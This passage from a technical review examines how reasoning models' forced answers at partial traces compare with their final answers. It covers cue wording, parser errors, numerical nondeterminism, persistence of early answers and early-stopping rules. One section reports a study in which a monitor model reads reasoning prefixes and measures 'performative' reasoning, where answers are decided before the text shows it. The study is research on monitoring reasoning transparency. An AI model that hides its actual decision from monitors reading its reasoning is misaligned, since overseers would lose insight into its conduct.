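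A suitable cue prevents most of this behavior. In tests on R1-Distill-14B with DEER, adding a transition phrase before the marker reduced the share of runs with a second marker from 16.3% to 0.1%, and opening a boxed answer after the marker reduced it to 1.6%. Accuracy changed by little more than one point in either case, though individual answers may still have changed. When the second marker was forbidden instead, the model wrote even longer answer sections and its accuracy fell by about four points.

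Forced-answer tests with a strict format and a low token limit are therefore safer than these early-stopping runs, especially if the experimenter writes the start of the answer, as Datta and colleagues do. If the experimenter sets a token limit but doesn't start the answer, a model that resumes reasoning will tend to give no answer. With neither safeguard, the model can go on reasoning until it answers by itself, so the answer is no longer forced.

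### Parsing errors and numerical differences

A program can also record two equivalent answers as different. Mo and colleagues report that when one component was missing, their grading software fell back without warning on a simpler comparison that would mark 0.5 as wrong when the reference was 1/2. The only symptom was low accuracy. They changed the software so that it does not run without the component.

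In another case, their stored results had an answer marked wrong because its two terms were in a different order from the reference. This one problem appeared in six of their 18 combinations of model, problem set and random seed, and lowered measured accuracy by a point in each. A match rate has the same weakness because it also relies on a program to check whether two expressions are equal.

The rule for extracting an answer can also cause a difference. Koh and colleagues take the last boxed expression in a response. If a model boxes one answer, resumes its reasoning and boxes another, this rule records the second, but it would have recorded the first if a short token limit had ended the response before the second box.

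Even with greedy decoding and a perfect parser, the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the total. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 gives 1,010. Software that processes several prompts together may add numbers in a different order than it would for one prompt. These tiny differences can reverse the ranking of two tokens whose scores are almost equal.

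*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that batching can change greedy output, using a single prompt on Qwen3-8B. When the prompt was run in a batch of eight identical copies, the output differed from token 58 onwards from the output when it was run alone. Batches of 32 and 128 identical copies, and a mixed batch of 128, gave the same output as the prompt run alone. Because the test used only one prompt, it doesn't measure how often such changes happen.

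*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Accuracy under greedy decoding varied more across these combinations for reasoning models than for other models, but the variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the 16-bit formats also tested.

A forced-answer test keeps the saved trace fixed, so these numerical differences can alter only the few tokens of the answer. The differences should matter mainly when the model gives two answers nearly equal probability. They probably don't explain mismatches on a quarter or a third of problems, as in the TrAC experiment.

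### Controls that separate the causes

Researchers can separate many of these causes by changing one thing at a time.

Forcing an answer after the complete trace shows the effect of the interruption when no reasoning is missing, provided that the experimenter elicits this answer in the same way as the answers from partial traces. Suppose that, out of 100 traces, the forced answer matches the original final answer on 60 at the halfway point and on 75 after the complete trace. Then 40 traces produce a mismatch at the halfway point, but 25 produce one even with all of their reasoning.

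The traces that mismatch halfway may not be the same ones that mismatch when complete, so subtracting the two counts doesn't show that the missing half accounts for exactly 15 mismatches. Among the 75 traces whose complete-trace forced answer agrees with the original, anywhere from 15 to 40 could have a different answer halfway. The experimenter has to count them trace by trace, and some of the differences may still be due to sampling.

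Repeated draws measure that sampling noise. The experimenter keeps the prefix and cue fixed and elicits the forced answer many times. Two such draws agree with probability Σ *q*(*a*)². The experimenter can also restart the model at the natural end of its reasoning and sample new original answers, which agree with each other with probability Σ *p*(*a*)². These two rates provide a comparison for the match rate between contexts, because

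Σ (*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*))² = Σ *p*(*a*)² + Σ *q*(*a*)² − 2 Σ *p*(*a*) *q*(*a*).

The left side is zero only if the two contexts give every answer the same probability. In that case, answers from different contexts agree as often as answers from the same context. If the original context gives two answers 90% and 10%, and the forced context gives them 60% and 40%, the agreement rates within the contexts are 82% and 52%, which average 67%. The match rate between the contexts is 58%. The 9-point shortfall shows that the contexts differ, but much of the 42% mismatch would occur even if they didn't. Repeating a greedy answer while varying the batch or the hardware can instead reveal numerical differences.

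Using several cues on the same prefix isolates the effect of wording, provided the experimenter also knows how often repeated runs with the same cue give different answers. The effect seems to shrink as the trace nears its end. Yu and colleagues tried three equivalent cues after complete traces and found little difference in how well the resulting scores separated correct from incorrect responses. Mo and colleagues measured lower disagreement late in the trace, which is compatible with that finding, but neither result guarantees that individual answers stay the same.

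Forced answers that the parser can't read need a separate count. If 70 of 100 forced answers match, 15 differ and 15 are unreadable, the match rate is 70% if the unreadable ones count as mismatches and 82% if they are excluded. This choice can also change how the match rate varies with prefix length, because unreadable answers may be more common after short prefixes, where models are more likely to resume reasoning. Yu and colleagues store the raw text of every forced answer and a record of missing answers, so anyone with the files can correct the parser and recompute the match rate without running the model again.

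## How early do forced answers match the final answer?

On multiple-choice questions, the answer a model gives before any reasoning often matches the one it gives after the whole trace, but in mathematics it usually doesn't. Most of the evidence comes from multiple choice, where complete traces rarely produce the mismatches between forced and original answers that Yu and colleagues found in open-ended mathematics. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) replayed completed traces and compared the probabilities of the option letters. The most probable letter matched the original final answer in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, question set and prompt, so the forced answer after a complete trace is a good substitute for the original on these questions.

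### Four kinds of task

Datta and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 20B. Their multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, cut down to four options each. The other tasks were mathematics problems with a numerical answer, writing a query for a search tool, and picking one tool from a list. Each task had 1,000 traces except the numerical one, which had 500. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with the smoothed value second where there are two:

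| Task | Trajectories with no switch (%) | Switches per trace | Transient flips per trace | Tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6 / 67.0 | 3.59 / 0.61 | 2.02 | 555 / 867 |
| Numerical answer | 19.4 / 23.5 | 7.15 / 1.64 | 3.40 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5 / 63.0 | 0.85 / 0.41 | 0.26 | 148 / 107 |
| Tool selection | 97.7 / 98.8 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.14 | 647 / 856 |

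Before smoothing, the answer a model gave when forced to respond without reasoning never changed in 50% to 68% of multiple-choice trajectories, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 31% of numerical ones. In tool selection, models almost always kept their first choice.

Datta and colleagues report about three transient flips per trace, which is roughly the average across all models and both multiple-choice and numerical questions. Averages for individual models range from 1.0 to 2.3 on multiple-choice questions and from 3.4 to 5.8 on numerical ones.

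### What the headline figures count

Datta and colleagues report in their abstract that, across all tasks, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32% of queries and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last switch. They don't state whether these figures are smoothed, but both fit the smoothed results better. If the four tasks are pooled by number of traces, 31.3% of the smoothed trajectories contain a switch, compared with 37.3% of the unsmoothed ones. The unweighted average of the four tasks' token counts is 756 with smoothing and 549 without.

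The 32% also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Leaving out tool selection, where the answer almost never changes, raises the unsmoothed share of trajectories with a switch from 37% to 51%.

The 760-token figure seems to average only the traces in which the answer switched. If an answer never changes, the whole trace should count as text after the decision. In tool selection, the answer never changed in 97.7% of trajectories, yet the table of results puts only 41.3% of the tokens after the last switch. With smoothing, only about 12 of 1,000 tool-selection traces switched, and they supply a quarter of the weight in the 760-token figure.

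In the multiple-choice traces where the answer changed, 35.7% of the tokens came after the last change, so on average the last change fell nearly two thirds of the way through. Even with smoothing, it fell past the middle. These figures don't support Datta and colleagues' own statement that changes typically happen early in the trace, although it may be true of the first change. The evidence that answers settle early comes mainly from the traces where the answer never changed.

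They also trained a probe to detect when the forced answer had reached its final value, and used it to stop the model. A single probe for all tasks saved Qwen3-4B 533 tokens per multiple-choice question and lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. On numerical problems, it saved 502 tokens per problem and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Larger savings on numerical problems lowered accuracy more, by 7.7 points for 861 tokens and 19.2 points for 1,048. The paper's text gives a loss of roughly 4% for 1,000 tokens, which doesn't match its table. The numerical losses in the table are all multiples of 1/78, so the test set probably had 78 problems, and a 1.3-point loss would be one problem.

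### Comparing forced answers with probes and a reader

A forced answer shows what the model would answer at a certain point in the trace, but a person reading up to that point may not yet be able to tell what that answer is. *Reasoning Theater* measures this difference for DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that consists mostly of questions a model can answer by recall.

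The paper predicts the original final answer from each prefix in three ways, using the forced answer, an activation probe, and a *monitor*. The probe is trained on MMLU-Redux and applied unchanged to GPQA Diamond. The monitor, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the prefix and names the option the model seems likely to choose. The monitor is told not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" if the text shows no clear preference.

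A probe that read the activations at a single token predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU-Redux 31.9% of the time, averaged over all positions, compared with about 25% for guessing. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, reached 88.0%. The same probe trained on random labels stayed near chance, which suggests that the successful probe reads an answer already present in the activations rather than computing one itself.

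On MMLU-Redux, forced answers and probes predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started at around chance and improved gradually. *Reasoning Theater* calls reasoning "performative" when forced answers and probes predict the final answer better than the monitor does. Goodfire's post on the paper adds that the word does not imply deception.

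To measure this, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve to each method's accuracy. The score is the average difference between the curves' slopes across 5% slices of the trace. Suppose the accuracy of forced answers rises in a straight line from 85% to 95% over a trace, while the monitor's rises from 30% to 95%. With position running from 0 to 1, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.65, so the score is 0.55. A score near zero means that additional text raises the monitor's accuracy about as much as it raises the accuracy of the model's forced answers.

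| Model and questions | Forced answer against monitor | Probe against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.505 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.334 | 0.435 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.185 | 0.227 |

The gap in forced-answer scores between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose scores differ by less than a factor of two.

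The score is a difference in slopes, so it can't detect a constant lead. If forced answers stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the score would be zero, even though a reader could learn far less from the text than the model could already answer. The score is also bound to be high when forced answers start near their ceiling, because only the monitor then has room to improve. The monitor's instructions also make it cautious, and a reader more willing to guess would probably have closed some of the gap on MMLU-Redux.

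In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe gave its answer at least 90% probability from start to finish. In a separate task, the monitor labeled places where the text backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realization. These appeared 0.020 times per step in those 215 traces and 0.045 times in the others, and GPT-OSS showed a similar ratio. The researchers found no reliable link between the timing of these remarks and the shifts in the probe, so a "wait" in the text is some evidence that the answer is still open but poor evidence that it is changing at that moment.

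Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 33% on GPQA Diamond. Accuracy was 97% of its original level on MMLU-Redux and 101% on GPQA Diamond, according to the post on *Reasoning Theater*.

### Whether larger models answer earlier

*Reasoning Theater* repeats the MMLU-Redux comparison on four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they were trained on its outputs. Probe accuracy, averaged over the trace, was 55.4% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64.5% for 7 billion, 71.8% for 14 billion and 73.4% for 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The paper attributes the effect of size to larger models recalling more of the answers, while smaller ones have to work them out. This explanation fits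 the difference between easy and hard questions.

Forced answers support the trend less well than probes do. In the two smallest models, they were much less accurate than the probes. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, they started about as accurate as the probes but became less accurate in the second half of the trace. These models may rarely have encountered abrupt stops in training, so their forced answers may not reflect all the information in their activations. The evidence about size therefore comes mainly from the probes. Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend with size. The share of multiple-choice trajectories without a switch was 58.6%, 50.5%, 55.4% and 67.9% for Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, respectively.

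### How the probabilities develop

A match counts the same whether the model gives its answer a probability of 30% or 99%. Ballon and colleagues tracked the probability of the option the model would choose after the complete trace. It generally rose with each tenth of the trace on both GPQA Diamond and the full ten-option MMLU-Pro. The exception came from the formatting problem in Qwen3-8B.

Accuracy rose as models received more of the reasoning trace. On GPQA Diamond, it started at 30.8–42.3% without reasoning, and on MMLU-Pro it rose from 40.4–50.4% to 61.1–79.4%. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace. Part of that late rise may come from copying stated conclusions, but many correct answers were still not available in the first half.

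A rising probability is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. Early in the trace, the models' confidence was 5 to 15 points higher for correct forced answers than for incorrect ones on GPQA Diamond, and 10 to 30 points higher on MMLU-Pro. By the end, this difference had almost disappeared in most models because confidence in incorrect answers had also risen.

### Forecasts made without reasoning

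Forecasting questions have no list of options, so an early answer is less likely to match by luck. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a reasoning model trained to predict news events. They sampled ten answers per question with normal reasoning and ten with the reasoning section closed before the model wrote anything in it. The forced answer matched the most common normal answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two sets built from Al Jazeera's news coverage. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning.

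The most common of ten answers varies less than a single original final answer, so the match rate with a single answer would probably be lower. There is also reason to expect high agreement in this task, because reasoning can't supply relevant news that is missing from the prompt. On the test set, reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points.

Sarfati and colleagues then sorted the questions by how widely the model spread its probability across answers before reasoning. They took the eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities *p*ᵢ to sum to 1, and calculated the entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, which is zero when one answer has all the probability. In the third of questions with the lowest entropy, accuracy was 54% without reasoning and 56% with it. In the middle third, it rose from 35% to 39%, and in the highest third from 9% to 13%. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning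 corrected it 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time, so much of the agreement between forced and final answers in this experiment was on wrong answers.

### Answering better or only stopping sooner

Most of these results give an answer's position as a percentage of trace length, which makes it hard to compare models or settings that produce traces of different lengths. An answer that appears after 300 tokens of a 1,000-token trace is at 30%. If a new prompt shortens the trace to 500 tokens without changing the first 300, the same answer is at 60%.

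Carlon and colleagues compared GPT-OSS runs at the same number of tokens and recorded whether each run had finished. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with effort settings that control how long it reasons. For each question, they noted where the low- or medium-effort run stopped by itself, cut the high-effort trace at the same length, and forced an answer from both. The lower-effort answers were more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 points in all eight combinations of model, question set and effort setting.

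Most of the lower-effort run's lead came from stopping sooner, so the lead doesn't show that lower effort produces better reasoning per token. The runs were compared at the point where the lower-effort run had finished, when the high-effort run was usually still working. Carlon and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy at a fixed 512 tokens and broke the difference into parts. Questions that only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to its lead, while questions that neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2. High effort could still be more accurate if it was allowed to finish.

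Prompts had a different effect on Qwen3-14B. Announcing a token limit shortened its traces by 12% to 17% but did not consistently change accuracy at the same cutoff. Asking it to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer raised its MMLU-Pro accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. The share of runs that had finished correctly by then rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. Among the 2,476 pairs in which neither run had finished, the forced answers were still 2.7 percentage points more accurate with this prompt (95% interval, 0.6 to 5.0). Finishing sooner can't explain that part of the gain, so the unfinished reasoning must have been somewhat more useful. At 2,048 tokens, the benefit was uncertain.

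Measuring progress in tokens also creates a selection problem. At 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces on GPQA Diamond were still running. As the token count rises, a match rate based only on running traces would describe a less and less typical set of questions, probably the harder ones.

### Difficulty, answer format and chance

Some early matches are luck, and how many depends on the number of options. Suppose that a model can already give its eventual answer on a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among *n* options on the rest. The match rate is then

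*m* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, so *k* = (*m* − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*).

A match rate of 60% corresponds to a *k* of 47% with four options, 56% with ten, and nearly 60% when the answer is open-ended. If a model favors certain letters, as the weak models tested by Bentham and colleagues did, even more of the agreement is due to chance.

Chance can't account for the whole difference between multiple-choice and numerical questions, since lucky guesses rarely produce a trajectory in which the answer never switches. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 14.6 points on multiple-choice questions and 60.3 points on numerical problems. But the numerical problems were all mathematics, while the multiple-choice questions covered many subjects, so Datta and colleagues' results don't separate the effect of format from that of subject. Subject clearly matters too, because the results for algebra and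 school science differed widely in the 2023 experiment by Lanham and colleagues, where every task was multiple choice.

When Qwen3-4B stopped at random after about a tenth of its reasoning, its search query had an average similarity of 0.90 to the final one. Datta and colleagues used exactly 0.90 as the threshold for counting two queries as the same, so a slightly stricter or looser threshold could considerably change the share of stable trajectories.

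Models usually settle on an answer later when questions are harder. On GPQA Diamond, Datta and colleagues found no switch in 35.5% of trajectories, a smaller share than for any model on their main multiple-choice set. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, only 16.4% of tokens came after the last switch. Datta and colleagues report that 32% to 67% of tokens follow the last switch on hard benchmarks, but this range is for smoothed trajectories. Without smoothing, it is 16% to 50%.

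Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, doesn't fit the pattern. Accuracy was only 5.2%, yet 39.2% of the trajectories had no switch, a higher share than on GPQA Diamond. If the model can't solve a question by reasoning, the trace may contain nothing that would change its initial wrong answer. Difficulty would then delay the answer only on questions the model can make progress on. The forecasting results are consistent with this explanation.

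### What an average match rate leaves out

A high match rate doesn't show how many answers persist, because it doesn't track individual traces from one cut to the next. Suppose the match rate is 90% at each of ten cuts. The share of traces that match at every cut could be anywhere from 0%, if a different tenth mismatches each time, to 90%, if the same tenth always does. If mismatches were independent, it would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

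The same problem affects the average number of switches. Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice trajectories averaged 3.59 switches, but 58.6% had none, so the rest must have averaged 8.7. The corresponding figure for numerical problems is 8.9. Among trajectories with at least one switch, the forced answers changed about equally often on the two tasks, and the overall averages differ mainly because far more of the numerical trajectories changed. Datta and colleagues say that trajectories with a switch usually have only a few, but their plot of the counts uses smoothed data, in which these averages fall to about two.

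Single traces can also look settled when they aren't. In one example from *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1 works out what a line of Python code would print. The probe gave one option the highest probability from the start, and that probability passed 90% after the text had covered all four options. At step 38, the text reached the difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and the probe's top choice changed to another option.

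## Does an answer that appears early persist as the prefix grows?

Early forced answers often change as the prefix grows, especially in mathematics. Sometimes the model stops giving an early answer but returns to it later, and sometimes it replaces the answer permanently. Comparing the early answer with the final one detects only the permanent replacements.

### What separate match rates can establish

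Match rates at two cuts generally give only a range for the share of early matches that persist. Suppose that, out of 100 traces, the forced answer matches the original final answer on 80 at the halfway point and on 85 at three-quarters. The number that match at both cuts could be as low as 65, if all 15 traces that mismatch at three-quarters matched at halfway, or as high as 80, if none of them did. Between 81.25% (65/80) and 100% of the early matches therefore persist to the second cut. For any two match rates *a* and *b*, the share of all traces that match at both cuts lies between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

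More cuts make the range wider, so the experimenter has to link the answers from each trace to find the actual number.

A match rate at a single prefix length sets an upper limit on persistence if the reference is the answer forced after the complete trace. If 80% of the answers forced halfway through the trace match this reference, the other 20% did not persist to the end. Any of the matching answers may also have changed and later changed back, so the share that persisted could be below 80%.

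### Right, then wrong, then right in addition

In Dalton's addition experiments, the model could usually give the right answer before it wrote anything, lost it while it worked, and recovered it near the end. One experiment used 100 problems, 64 with two-digit numbers and 36 with four-digit numbers. Two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct each wrote a trace for every problem. The SFT version had completed only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. The full version had also completed preference training and reinforcement learning. Dalton gave every trace to both versions and measured their accuracy:

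| Version answering | Version that wrote the trace | No reasoning (%) | Two-thirds of the trace (%) | Complete trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 99 | 19 | 89 |
| SFT | Full | 99 | 22 | 96 |
| Full | SFT | 98 | 20 | 91 |
| Full | Full | 98 | 17 | 95 |

With its own traces, the SFT version went from 99 correct answers to 19 after two-thirds of the trace, then back up to 89. These totals imply that at least 80 of the 99 early correct answers had disappeared by the two-thirds point, and that the model went from right to wrong to right on at least 69 problems. Comparing only the first and last answers would have missed this, because the model answered at least 88 problems correctly both times.

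The probability of the correct answer followed the same pattern. For the SFT version with its own traces, the geometric mean of this probability was about 86% without reasoning, 2.5% after a third of the trace, 0.1% after two-thirds and 31% after the full trace. The low values partway through indicate that the model's wrong answers were not simply near-ties between two candidates. The final 31% is far below the 89% accuracy because a few very low values sharply reduce a geometric mean.

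On ten problems, both versions could answer correctly without reasoning, but the SFT version's trace ended in a wrong answer. When given the entire trace, the SFT version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the full version on seven.

The requests in this experiment differed slightly because Dalton added an answer cue after a partial trace but not at the other two points. A separate experiment avoided this difference by using the same cue at every cut. It covered 45 problems with four-digit numbers and 32 with six-digit numbers, using traces from all three training stages. Each version answered from its own traces and from those of the other two. Among traces that had originally ended correctly, accuracy again formed a U. It often started high, fell sharply after the first few steps and rose near the end. The depth of the U varied, but it appeared for both number lengths and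 every version.

An invented example illustrates the middle of the U. To add 4,827 and 1,956, a model might start by writing that 7 + 6 = 13, then put down 3 and carry 1. If the experimenter demands the final answer at this point, the model may return 13 or some other partial result instead of 6,783. By the end of the trace, the model has written all four digits and only has to combine them. Dalton likewise suggests that an unfinished calculation can push the model towards intermediate quantities, even if it still has the information it needs for the answer. The recovery might come from completing the sum, combining results already written down, or checking an answer that was available all along. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

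Dalton also measured persistence directly, by finding each trajectory's stable point with the correct sum as the reference. The share of trajectories that had reached this point varied with the version that wrote the trace, the version that answered and the length of the numbers:

| Position in the trace | Stably correct trajectories, lowest to highest group (%) |
|---|---|
| Halfway | 0–18.8 |
| 80% | 0–44.4 |
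| End | 40.0–84.4 |

The table counts a trace as stable only if a correct answer persisted. It includes traces that originally ended in a wrong answer, but these can't explain the low figures at the halfway point, because 62.5% to 89% of the traces in each group had ended correctly and at most 18.8% were stable by then. The figures for the longest prefix are lower than they might be because it omits the last piece of reasoning, which often states the answer.

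Short arithmetic is an unusual test of persistence. The models could do most of the smaller sums without writing anything, so a trace could do little to improve those answers but could still disturb many of them. Some of that early success may have been recall. Dalton searched the public post-training data for a related set of test equations and found 76 of the 98 two-digit sums, one four-digit sum and no six-digit sums. Intermediate results in addition are also numbers, which a model can easily return as the final answer, whereas the steps of a multiple-choice problem seldom look like an option letter. This may be one reason why Datta and colleagues found no switch in more than half of their multiple-choice trajectories. All of Dalton's results come from one family of 7-billion-parameter models, in a variant trained to keep its responses short.

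### Repeated answers that the model later abandoned

In longer traces, a model may give the same answer several times in a row and still finish with a different one. Mo and colleagues elicited an answer every 64 tokens from 1,500 traces that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had written for 500 mathematics problems. In 736 of the traces, the model gave the same answer three times in a row but finished with a different one. Of these, 620 (84.2%) ended correctly, so the further reasoning had corrected a wrong answer. The other traces ended correctly more often, about 95% of the time, probably because they included more of the easy problems.

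In only 186 traces (12%) did the model give the same forced answer from beginning to end, not counting cuts where it gave no answer. That answer was correct in all but four of them. But at the first point where three confident-sounding answers in a row agreed, the answer was correct only 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the same traces ran to the end.

One problem gives the sine of an angle as 7/25 and asks for the cosine of a related angle, which is −24/25. The model's most persistent answer was a placeholder, 0, which it gave at each of the first 27 cuts, through token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace. It then answered B eight times, although the problem has no answer options. It gave the correct value once, letters at the next 14 cuts, and the correct value again at the last seven.

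Such placeholders seem to be common among repeated wrong answers. In the 134 cases that two annotators labeled for Mo and colleagues, the model had settled on a wrong value in only 24.6% and had not yet settled on any value in 56.7%. The rest were the format errors described earlier. This fits the finding that early answers often change with the wording of the cue. However, these cases came from an exploratory run that cut traces off at 3,072 tokens, where unsettled answers are probably most common.

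A longer run of identical answers is better evidence that an answer will last, but it takes longer to obtain. Mo and colleagues tested this on 3,420 traces from two models and three sets of mathematics problems, eliciting an answer every 128 tokens. Their rule stopped the model once it had written at least 512 tokens and the last *W* forced answers were all the same. The table leaves out traces that reached their length limit before finishing, except in the last column, which gives the savings after subtracting the tokens spent on forced answers:

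| Identical answers required (*W*) | Stops | Stops on an answer the trace later abandoned (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,167 | 60.3 | 91.8 |
| 3 | 3,037 | 33.7 | 75.9 |
| 5 | 2,888 | 20.5 | 59.7 |
| 12 | 2,045 | 10.6 | 32.0 |
| 24 | 887 | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| 30 | 611 | 7.2 | 8.2 |

Twelve identical answers cover about 1,400 tokens of reasoning, yet 216 of the 2,045 stops (10.6%) still fell on an answer that the model would have changed later. In 155 of these, stopping gave a wrong answer where the full trace reached the right one. In 45, both answers were wrong, and in only 16 did stopping keep a right answer that the model would have lost. The net loss was 139 correct answers, or 6.8 per 100 stops.

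Mo and colleagues point out that 93.3% of these traces ended correctly, so some of the imbalance between 155 and 16 was to be expected. Counting traces that ran out of tokens as wrong raises the 16 to 57 and leaves the 155 unchanged. The 10.6% is a lower bound on how often answers failed to persist, because it compares only the answer at the stop with the final answer and so misses answers that changed after the stop and then changed back.

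Mo and colleagues conclude from the flattening at around 7% that no amount of agreement removes the risk. The table doesn't quite establish this, because each row describes a different group of traces. Thirty answers at 128-token intervals require at least 3,840 tokens, so shorter traces, which probably belong to easier problems, can't trigger the strictest rule. Even if longer agreement is more reliable within any given trace, the overall share could still level off because the remaining traces are probably harder.

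### When answer-convergence stopping works

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, drew a more optimistic conclusion from a stricter measure. They cut each trace after every sentence and found where the forced answer stopped changing. Their Answer Convergence Ratio is that sentence's position divided by the total number of sentences, so an answer that settles at the seventh of ten sentences has a ratio of 0.7. Unlike Dalton's measure, it includes answers that settle on a wrong value.

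They then built a rule that stops a model after ten consecutive sentences lead to the same answer. The table gives the most common ratio for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, followed by the results of the rule across five models:

| Questions | Most common ratio | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | near 0 | +0.8 to +4.0 | 21–45 |
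| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | about 0.8 | −9.4 to 0 | 6–55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | about 0.8 | −39.0 to −23.0 | 58–77 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | about 0.9 | −19.2 to −2.0 | 55–81 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | about 0.9 | −60.0 to −23.3 | 74–87 |

On factual questions, the answer usually stopped changing almost at once, and stopping early even helped a little, since further reasoning could lead the model to abandon a correct answer. In one trace about who voiced Nala in *The Lion King*, the model suggests Moira Kelly, which is correct, then rejects the name because it doesn't sound right and moves on to others.

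Only one of the five models, QwQ-32B, achieved the abstract's result of saving over 40% on Natural Questions with better accuracy. The other four saved 21% to 37%. Mo and colleagues also object that these savings leave out the tokens used to elicit the intermediate answers.

Liu and Wang's rule stopped far too early in competition mathematics. If the answer in a typical MATH-500 trace settles about 80% of the way through, even a perfect rule could save only about a fifth of the trace. Their rule saved 58% to 77%, so it must usually have stopped before the answer settled. Mo and colleagues cite a reproduction by Min and colleagues in which the same rule lost 23 to 59 percentage points.

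According to the abstract, models typically converge after 60% of the reasoning steps on mathematics. This may be compatible with the peaks at 0.8 and 0.9, because some traces settle much earlier and lower the average. But the 60% figure makes the typical trace sound more redundant than the peaks suggest.

Forced answers are much steadier near the end of a trace. Mo and colleagues elicited an answer every 64 tokens on 1,500 traces, and in 1,205 of them the last five answers were identical. This is good evidence that the answer had settled, though the conclusion has often appeared in the text by then. But 90.4% of these traces were correct, about the same as for the traces as a whole, so the agreement is poor evidence that the answer is right.

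### Confidence as a guide to persistence

A model's confidence in its current answer may predict whether that answer will persist better than the number of times the model has repeated it. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 agreement rules, which differed in how many answers they examined, what share had to agree, and how often they prompted the model for one. They set three targets in advance, the strictest of which was to use at least 10% fewer tokens while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. On the problems reserved for choosing a rule, no agreement rule met any of the targets, while DEER, which uses confidence instead, met all three.

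At a saving of 28%, DEER lost 0.5 points of accuracy, while the best agreement rule lost 6.0. At 33%, they lost 2.0 and 8.3 points. DEER prompts for a trial answer only at transitions in the reasoning, so its advantage might have come from better timing. Mo and colleagues therefore tested agreement at DEER's positions and confidence at the positions their own rules used. For a saving of at least 10%, moving the agreement rules to DEER's positions increased their loss from 2.7 to 3.8 points. Using confidence at the agreement rules' original positions turned the loss into a gain of 0.7 points.

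How badly agreement fails depends partly on how the results are averaged. Mo and colleagues gave equal weight to each combination of model, problem set and random seed, although some sets had only six or eight problems. With that weighting, the best agreement rule that lost no more than one point saved 0.2% of tokens. When every problem had equal weight, it saved 9.1%, just short of the 10% target.

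Liu and Wang also got better results when, instead of relying on repetition, they trained a small network to predict from the model's activations whether the answer had settled. On MATH-500, this method saved 10% to 32% of tokens and lost one to five points of accuracy, far less accuracy than the ten-sentence rule lost. The MATH-500 test set had only 100 problems, so one point is a single problem, and they did not try the method on AIME.

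The advantage of confidence over agreement is less clear outside competition mathematics. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) compared DEER with the agreement-based DynaSoR on seven sets of questions, most of which tested knowledge or the ability to combine facts from a text. DEER was not consistently more accurate. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was 70.8% after full reasoning, 67.8% with DEER and 69.3% with DynaSoR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 72.5%, 70.6% and 70.5%. DEER used fewer tokens than full reasoning, while DynaSoR used 26% to 52% more when input tokens were counted.

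Confident answers don't always persist. Shen and Yao recorded an intermediate answer when Qwen3-8B reached a set level of confidence and compared it with the answer after full reasoning. The two differed on 17.4% of MMLU-Pro questions and 21.5% of questions from MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems.

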